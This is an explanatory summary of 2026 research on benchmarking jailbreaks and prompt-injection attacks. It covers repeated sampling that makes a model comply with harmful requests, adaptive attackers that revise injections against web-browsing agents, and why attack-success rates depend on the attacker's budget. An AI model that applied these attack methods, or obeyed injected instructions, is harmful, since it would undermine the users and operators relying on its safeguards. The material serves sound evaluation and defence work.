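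Repeating a harmful request is sometimes enough to make a model comply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2, without disguising them. A language-model judge found no successes when the model answered each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when the model answered each 100 times.

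An attacker who learns from each reply can succeed more often than one who repeats the same attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with recorded prompt injections and then with an attacker that could revise each one over up to 64 attempts. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the seven agents.

| Agent | Recorded injection | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
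|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Sonnet 5 looked the weakest of the four models on the recorded injections, although it was the strongest against the adaptive attacker. For Kimi K2, 64 independent attempts per task with an average success rate of 0.59% would break at most 32% of the tasks, so most of the rise to 95% must come from revising the attacks.

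An attacker with a larger budget can keep finding weaknesses long after the first hundred queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker, also Gemini 4 Argon, had 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget.

If the judge is accurate, a budgeted success rate is a minimum for how often attackers could succeed in those scenarios, since a better attacker could use the same attacks and find others. A rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports running the trained attacker PISmith against several defended models. In most cases, the attacker never earned any reward. The paper does not count this as robustness, because the attacker's training had failed.

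Testers can still use such rates to compare two versions of an agent, if the scenarios, attacker, judge and budget stay the same. *Fair ASR* (2026) recommends plotting success against the number of queries instead of reporting one figure, because changing the budget can change which of two attacks looks stronger.
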